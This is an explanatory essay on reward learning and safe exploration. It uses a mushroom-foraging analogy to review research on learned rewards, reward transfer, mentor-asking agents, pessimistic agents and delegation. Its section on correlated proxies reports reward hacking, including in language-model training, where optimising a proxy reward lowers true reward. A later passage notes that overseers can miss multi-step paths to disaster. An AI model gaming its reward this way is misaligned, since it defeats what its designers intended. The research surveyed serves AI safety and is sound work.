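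Fluri and colleagues (2024) state the general problem in the subtitle of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*: "Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret". For a one-step choice, the average error on test data does limit the regret, but the limit is looser when some options are rare in those data. Let ε be the average absolute error on the test data, and let p be the share of the rarest option in those data. A forager who takes the option with the highest estimate loses at most the amount by which they overrated it plus the amount by which they underrated the best option. Those two errors contribute at least p times their sum to ε, so the loss is at most ε/p.

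A low enough average error is therefore sufficient, but the rarer the rarest option is, the lower the error must be. In the mushroom example, ε is 14/3,000 and p is 1/3,000, so the forager could lose up to 14 points on a single pick. For any fixed error above zero, a rare enough option makes the guarantee useless. The forager also has to estimate ε from a sample, and a sample of 1,000 mushrooms has about a 72 per cent chance of containing no gold one.

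Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this gap to define reward hacking. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and a stand-in reward that correlates with the true one in the situations that arise under this policy. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the stand-in gives less true reward than the base policy. In their traffic simulation, average speed correlated with short journey times under typical driving, but not once they optimised speed. The same happened in simulations of pandemic control and blood-sugar control, and in language-model training. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that such failures become more likely with more optimisation, and less likely when the two rewards are closer together.

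Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty for departing from the base policy can prevent this. They recommend basing the penalty on which situations the agent reaches and what it does there, not only on how its actions differ in each situation. For the forager, the penalty would count all the time it spends in the glade as well as the one unusual turn that led there.

Developers of language models commonly test a reward model by how often it ranks two answers correctly. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between this accuracy and how well a model performs after training on the reward. Part of the reason may be that benchmark answers can differ substantially from those the model produces during training, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out. A designer should therefore repeat the test on the trained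 model's own answers.

### Moving to a new environment

The three sets of rewards explained the expert's choices at the fork equally well, but they predict different choices if someone first removes the spotted red mushroom. An expert with β = 1 would then go left 67 per cent of the time under the true rewards, 2 per cent under one alternative and 99 per cent under the other. A few walks at the altered fork would probably be enough to tell which set is right.

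*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an algorithm. The learner chooses among several versions of an environment and asks the expert for demonstrations in the chosen one. In a robotics laboratory, for example, the versions could differ in the weight or friction of an object. The learner first goes through all the versions in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward, then always chooses the version that would add the most information where earlier demonstrations provided the least.

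The expected loss from using the inferred reward in the worst version of the environment provably shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds, however many versions there are. For environments outside the set, the loss shrinks at the same rate, but only down to an error that more demonstrations can't remove. In experiments, the method needed as few as a fifth of the demonstrations that competing methods needed to learn an equally transferable reward.

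The proof also suggests a check before moving to a new environment. The bound on the loss is largest where watching the expert would still teach the forager the most, so if they would learn a lot from the expert there, they shouldn't yet trust their reward function. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly proves that a reward learned from two experts transfers better the more their environments differ in where actions lead. However, Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows how noisy the expert is. If the expert doesn't behave as assumed, the guarantee includes an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short.

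Hao and colleagues study a learner that can't ask for more demonstrations but has ordinary records, without rewards, from the new environment. Their method infers the reward in the old environment and plans with it in the new one by solving both problems together. If the learner solved them in sequence, any remaining error in the inferred reward would directly affect the plan. Solving them together removes that direct effect, but not the error from misjudging where actions lead.

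The sepsis simulation changed how patients responded to treatment and gave the learner 2,500 expert episodes from before the change and 25,000 ordinary episodes from after it. The two-step method's estimates of how well patients would do had a mean squared error of 83, compared with 6.7 for the joint method. Nearly all of the difference came from the treatments that the learned policy selected. Yet regret was 0.171 for the two-step method and 0.168 for the joint method, so the two-step method chose almost equally good treatments while badly misjudging their value. This error matters little to an agent that has to choose one of the treatments, but a forager deciding whether to eat at all needs an accurate estimate of the value.

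## Acting when a mistake cannot be undone

The forager will eventually find a mushroom that their tests didn't cover, however carefully they test their estimates. Suppose it looks like a spotted green one but has an unfamiliar ring round its stem. The forager thinks there is a 99 per cent chance that it is worth +3 and a 1 per cent chance that it is deadly. They can eat it, leave it and get a reward of 0, or ask an expert.

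### Three rules for one mushroom

A forager who acts on the average estimate eats the mushroom if its expected reward is positive. If death counts as −D points, the expected reward is 0.99 × 3 − 0.01 × D, which is positive for any D below 297. A score of −100 for death is therefore too mild, even though the worst ordinary mushroom scores only −3. The forager will eat this mushroom and every other one like it, and risks of 1 per cent soon add up.

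A designer can also penalise death too little by setting no explicit penalty. If death just ends the rewards, the forager loses their later meals. At 1.75 points per patch and a discount factor of 0.9, those meals are worth 15.75 points in total, so the forager would accept up to a 16 per cent chance of death for one spotted green mushroom. With a discount factor of 0.99, they would accept up to 1.7 per cent, and so would still eat the one with the ring.

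A forager can instead judge each option by its worst plausible result. The exact score for death then doesn't matter, as long as it is negative, but someone has to decide which results are plausible. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), the agent keeps its most probable hypotheses, adding them in order of probability until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. With β = 0.95, the forager keeps only the hypothesis that the mushroom is harmless, so they eat the mushroom. With β = 0.995, they also keep the hypothesis that it is deadly, so they leave it. If β is very close to 1, they may leave every mushroom, since almost any mushroom is deadly under some hypothesis. Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 experiments in which Gaskett found that such extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

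Now suppose that asking lowers the agent's reward by half a point, and that the expert recognises 99 per cent of deadly mushrooms and never rejects a harmless one. The table shows the expected reward for each choice.

| Score for death | Eat | Leave | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 2.77 | 0 | 2.47 |
| −100 | 1.97 | 0 | 2.46 |
| −1,000 | −7.03 | 0 | 2.37 |
| −10,000 | −97.03 | 0 | 1.47 |

Asking is the best choice for any score for death between about −50 and −24,700, so the forager needs only a rough estimate of how bad death is. This is useful because watching an expert reveals almost nothing about that score, as the thousand refusals showed. If the expert recognises only half of the deadly mushrooms, the range in which asking is best shrinks to between −100 and −494.

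The forager asks what the expert would do now, and does it. An expert available for this is called a mentor. These questions differ from the ones a learner chooses in advance to find out a reward function.

### Why a few questions are not enough

A forager who asked the mentor about every mushroom would be as safe as the mentor but never become independent. In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues studied whether an agent can ask less and less often and still be almost as safe. As before, each payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in one round, and the payoffs multiply, so the agent's regret is the mentor's chance of surviving all the rounds minus the agent's chance. The agent succeeds if its regret and the share of rounds in which it asks both approach 0 as the number of rounds, T, grows.

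The agent never observes a payoff, because surviving an action doesn't reveal how likely it was to be fatal. It learns only from what the mentor does when asked. Slow poisons are therefore no harder for the agent to learn about than fast ones, a benefit that Plaut and colleagues don't discuss.

In general, an agent that rarely asks its mentor for help can't guarantee that it will be nearly as likely to survive as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any agent whose share of steps spent asking for help approaches 0, the worst-case regret approaches 1. In that worst case, the mentor is certain to survive and the agent almost certainly doesn't.

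To see why, suppose mushrooms vary only in shade, and the shades fall into 10,000 narrow bands. In each band, either eating or leaving is right, and the answer for one band doesn't help with any other. The wrong action carries a 1 in 20,000 risk of death in the middle of a band, falling to zero at its edges. The forager asks 1,000 times in a million rounds, so they have to guess in at least 9,000 of the bands. They guess wrong about 450,000 times, at an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Although no single mistake is very dangerous, their chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

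Plaut and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the mentor's policy is reasonably simple, in that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is learnable in the ordinary sense, where mistakes are harmless. A class is learnable in this sense if it has a finite VC dimension and the situations don't concentrate too heavily in a few places. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains a policy giving each possible combination of answers. Rules of the form "eat any mushroom darker than this" have a VC dimension of 1. For any one mushroom, some rule accepts it and another rejects it, but no rule accepts the lighter of two mushrooms and rejects the darker. If an adversary picks the situations, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition.

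Under either condition, the regret and the rate of asking both approach 0. The agent works as follows.

1. Give every candidate policy a weight.
2. In a small random share of rounds, ask the mentor, and reduce the weight of each policy that would have acted differently.
3. In the other rounds, draw a policy at random according to the weights and see which action it recommends.
4. Look for the most similar past situation in which the mentor took that same action. If it is too different from the present one, ask. Otherwise, take the action.

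So before eating a mushroom, the forager compares it with mushrooms the mentor chose to eat. This limits how dangerous each mistake can be, while the weights limit how many mistakes the forager makes.

### From staying alive to doing well

A forager whose only goal is survival could stay at home if the mentor did the same. The 2025 sequel by Plaut and colleagues adds rewards, in environments where some steps are irreversible and the agent is never reset. It measures regret as the difference between the total rewards the mentor and the agent would collect from the same starting point, so an agent that ends up in "Hell" while the mentor reaches "Heaven" has very large regret.

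Plaut and colleagues build the result from three reductions, each of which turns an algorithm for one problem into one for a harder problem. The numbers in the examples are illustrative.

1. **From constant feedback to occasional questions.** Take a standard algorithm that predicts the mentor's actions and sees the right answer after every round. Let the agent ask in a random share of rounds, and run the algorithm on those alone. If the algorithm makes at most 5 mistakes however long it runs, and the agent asks in a tenth of the rounds, then the agent makes at most 50 mistakes on average.
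2. **From few mistakes to little danger.** Use the result as a default, follow it in familiar situations, and ask in unfamiliar ones. Suppose the added risk of using an answer from a similar mushroom rises by at most 1 percentage point per millimetre of difference in size, and the forager asks whenever the difference exceeds a hundredth of a millimetre. Fifty mistakes then add at most half a percentage point to the risk of catastrophe.
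3. **From little danger to high reward.** This step needs no change to the algorithm. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the agent's total reward falls short of the mentor's by at most T + 1 times the bound on its added risk. Over 10,000 rounds, half a percentage point becomes at most about 50 points.

Avoiding disaster in one particular wood doesn't make an agent a good forager, but the last reduction relies on a broader guarantee. The agent never sees the payoffs, so its safety guarantee holds for every payoff function that fits the assumptions. Plaut and colleagues can therefore choose payoffs that represent where each action leads. They divide the lost reward into two parts. One comes from reaching worse places than the mentor would, and the other from choosing worse actions in the places the agent does reach. An agent that is safe under every allowed payoff function seldom strays from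 where the mentor would be. If it does stray, it can lose at most one point in each remaining round.

The agent doesn't need any information about the rewards either. It does well by imitating a mentor who does well, so the theorem doesn't show that it can surpass a mediocre mentor.

### The deadly lookalike

Both papers assume what Plaut and colleagues call local generalization, that an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe with action a, then

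|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

for every other situation x′. The right-hand side is the distance between the two situations, multiplied by a constant L.

Suppose a deadly mushroom differs from an edible one by only 0.01 on a scale of shades from 0 to 1. The mentor safely leaves the deadly one alone, but a forager who applies the mentor's answer for the edible one eats it and dies. L must then be at least 100. The forager doesn't need to know L, but the bound on its risk is proportional to L and soon exceeds 100 per cent. With three features and a million rounds, the sequel's recommended threshold for asking is about 0.03, so the deadly mushroom counts as familiar. If the default is to eat it, the forager won't ask. The threshold falls below 0.01 only when the forager plans for more than 100 million rounds.

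Plaut and colleagues consider a similar case, in which the risk of cancer jumps once a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 mm. They reply that a better description of the spots would place 3 mm and 3.1 mm far apart. The agent needs only a way to measure how unfamiliar a situation is, not the description itself. This is a fair answer when somebody already knows where the danger begins. But a forager can treat two otherwise identical mushrooms as far apart only if he knows that a ring on the stem matters, and lookalikes are dangerous mainly to foragers who have never noticed the ring. If the two mushrooms are the same in everything the forager can perceive, no value of L is large enough.

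Plaut and colleagues show that without this assumption, an agent that asks less and less often is again almost certain to fail in the worst case, even if the mentor's policy is as simple as "act differently within one range of shades". Suppose one of the 10,000 bands is deadly, and the forager again asks 1,000 times in a million rounds. The forager will meet the deadly band about a hundred times, but has at least a 90 per cent chance of never asking about it. The theorem also counts wrongly leaving a mushroom as fatal. A real forager could leave every shade they hadn't asked about, but they would miss most of the food in the wood.

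### Who the mentor is, and how much there is to ask

The guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, so the agent may inherit the mentor's risks. A mentor with a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying at each pick has a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand picks, and a forager who matches them does no better. Plaut and colleagues think a high-stakes application needs a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if there isn't one. The villager who has built up a tolerance to striped mushrooms would be a terrible mentor, because the mushrooms they eat safely could poison the forager.

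The mentor must also be available whenever the agent asks, but they only have to know one safe action, which is easier than recognising every danger. Some designs instead rely on a supervisor who watches the agent and steps in when it is about to cause a disaster. Cohen and Hutter point out that such a supervisor may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never have taken those actions themselves. Similarly, an experienced forager might never cook two particular mushrooms together, yet see no reason to stop a beginner from doing so.

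The number of questions is a bigger obstacle. With n features, the sequel's bounds on the number of questions and on the lost reward both grow roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). The table ignores the constants in the bound, so it shows only how quickly the bound grows.

| Features | Share of rounds spent asking, after a million rounds | Rounds until that share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
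| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 3 | 18% | 10¹⁶ |
| 6 | 37% | 10²⁸ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

The exponent reflects the number of questions needed to cover the space of situations. If the forager wants an answer for every tenth of each scale, they need 10 answers for one feature, 1,000 for three and a million for six. In the original mushroom world, which has only 84 patches, they could ask once in each. If each mushroom were instead represented by thousands of numbers from a camera, they would have to ask too many questions, unless a few of those numbers capture what makes a mushroom dangerous.

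Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs a lot of computation and a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody has, and it asks many questions. They suggest starting the agent with recorded demonstrations, which could greatly reduce the number of questions. The agent also can't learn from a near miss. A person who has had bad food poisoning will probably be more careful afterwards, but the model doesn't represent this.

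### Pessimists who respect precedent

Cohen and Hutter's agent considers many possible worlds, keeps the most probable ones as described above, and follows the policy whose worst result across them is best. It doesn't measure similarity. Their main safety theorem is that if the agent is pessimistic enough, then with high probability it will never cause an event that hasn't happened before, so such an event will happen only if the mentor causes it.

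The proof uses an imagined world, which in the mushroom example is exactly like the real one until somebody eats a mushroom with a ring on its stem. After that, every reward is 0 forever. Nobody has eaten one yet, so no observation contradicts the imagined world. If β is high enough, the agent keeps this world among those it considers, and eating the mushroom has a worst-case value of 0. The real rewards are always above 0, so the agent prefers almost any other action. If every available action has a worst-case value of 0, it asks the mentor.

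Designers don't have to list the dangers in advance, and the agent can respond to a small difference as readily as to a large one. It is therefore better suited to lookalikes than an agent that relies on distance, as long as the detail that distinguishes them appears somewhere in its observations. The drawback is that almost everything is new in some respect. If nobody has yet eaten a striped mushroom in the rain, a very pessimistic forager will wait for the mentor to do it first.

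The required β can also be very close to 1. Under the theorem, the chance of a violation is at most (1 − β)/(c × w), where w is the agent's initial probability for the true world and c is how probable the imagined world is compared with the true one. If w is one in a million and c is one in a thousand, guaranteeing at least a 99 per cent chance of no violation requires a β of 0.99999999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while at the start, which raises the probability the agent assigns to the true world before it takes over.

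The agent also asks the mentor for help when the mentor might do much better. It draws one possible world and one possible mentor policy from its beliefs and calculates how well that policy would do in that world. It asks for help when this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that its probability of asking approaches 0. The agent can also outperform the mentor. For example, if the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a coin, and heads gives twice as much reward as tails, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

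However, this result compares the agent with the mentor only from the agent's current situation, so only the theorem about new events protects against traps. Cohen and Hutter also give no limit on how long the agent takes to match the mentor, and the calculation is intractable unless the set of possible worlds is very simple.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that is similarly cautious even though it maximises its average reward. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of −L is possible. Once it is used to good rewards, it sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. If the best plan it can find has a value of −1 or less, it hands control to a mentor.

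This is the average rule with a deliberately harsh score for disaster, so the choice of L still matters. Suppose the agent's best plan has a chance p of leading to −L forever and otherwise earns 1 at every step. The plan's value is 1 − p(L + 1), and the agent hands over when p is at least 2/(L + 1). With L = 100, it would go ahead with a 1 per cent chance of disaster, but with L = 1,000 it would hand over at 0.2 per cent. Raising L also loosens the bound on how far the agent falls short of its mentors, because one term in that bound grows with the cube of L.

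Ebtekar and Cohen give a rate of learning, which Cohen and Hutter could not. The agent's prospects are about as good as they would be under its best mentor in all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps. To learn at this rate, the agent also hands control to a mentor at random times. The probability of a random handover at step t shrinks as t^(−1/3), while the stretches under a mentor slowly get longer. The share of time that mentors act eventually falls towards zero, but the paper's formulas imply that this can take a long time. With a discount factor of 0.99, mentors would still be acting about 70 per cent of the time after a million steps, and about 4 per cent after a trillion.

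### An adviser who sometimes finds the best action

All these guarantees compare the agent with a mentor. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) instead compares it with the best possible policy. This requires an adviser who never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and who takes a best action with at least some small probability in every situation. An adviser can meet both conditions and still usually perform poorly, like a villager who picks at random among the safe mushrooms.

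The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both where actions lead and how the adviser behaves. It samples a hypothesis according to its beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, then samples again. If the adviser would never take the agent's next action under any one of the hypotheses still on the list, the agent lets the adviser act instead. The agent removes a hypothesis once its probability becomes small enough.

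Suppose the forager is considering two hypotheses, that striped mushrooms are deadly and that they are harmless. The forager won't eat a striped mushroom while the first hypothesis is still possible. If the adviser eats one, the forager can rule out that hypothesis and eat them too. If the adviser keeps taking other mushrooms, the probability that striped ones are deadly gradually rises. A forager in Kosoy's scheme can therefore combine the adviser's knowledge of what is safe with their own calculation of what is best.

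Kosoy proves that the average reward lost per step approaches 0 as the agent plans further ahead, and that the number of times it delegates grows only as the fourth root of its planning horizon. An agent that plans ten thousand times further ahead would need about ten times as much help. This rate is far better than those in the table of features, but the result applies only to finite numbers of situations, actions and hypotheses. Plaut and colleagues note that an agent in the real world will probably never see exactly the same situation twice. The bound on delegations also grows with the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5. For the 15,625 sets of whole-number weights in the mushroom world, that factor alone is nearly two million.

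Kosoy's adviser also has to be safe every time. If the adviser eats a deadly lookalike by mistake even once, they may die, and the agent will rule out the hypothesis that could have protected it. A very good mentor would be enough for Plaut and colleagues' theorems, which allow the mentor some risk and guarantee only that the agent adds little to it.

### When there is nobody to ask

An agent with no one to ask can still choose not to act, just as a forager alone in the wood can leave a mushroom unpicked. In Liaw and Plaut's method, the agent abstains unless the situation is familiar enough. The method assumes that rewards change gradually between similar situations, so it fails when a poisonous mushroom looks like an edible one. The agent also stops experimenting wherever its results already show that acting is harmful. The bound on its regret grows exponentially with the number of features,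 so the method is mainly useful when there are few.

The agent also experiments in a wider region when there are more rounds, because it can tolerate a larger total loss over a longer period. This makes sense for lost money, which later rounds can win back, but it is wrong for a deadly mushroom, because a forager with more meals ahead has more to lose. The designer would have to limit the region by the worst acceptable single loss. Even then, the method depends on abstaining being safe, and a starving forager also takes a risk by leaving the mushroom.
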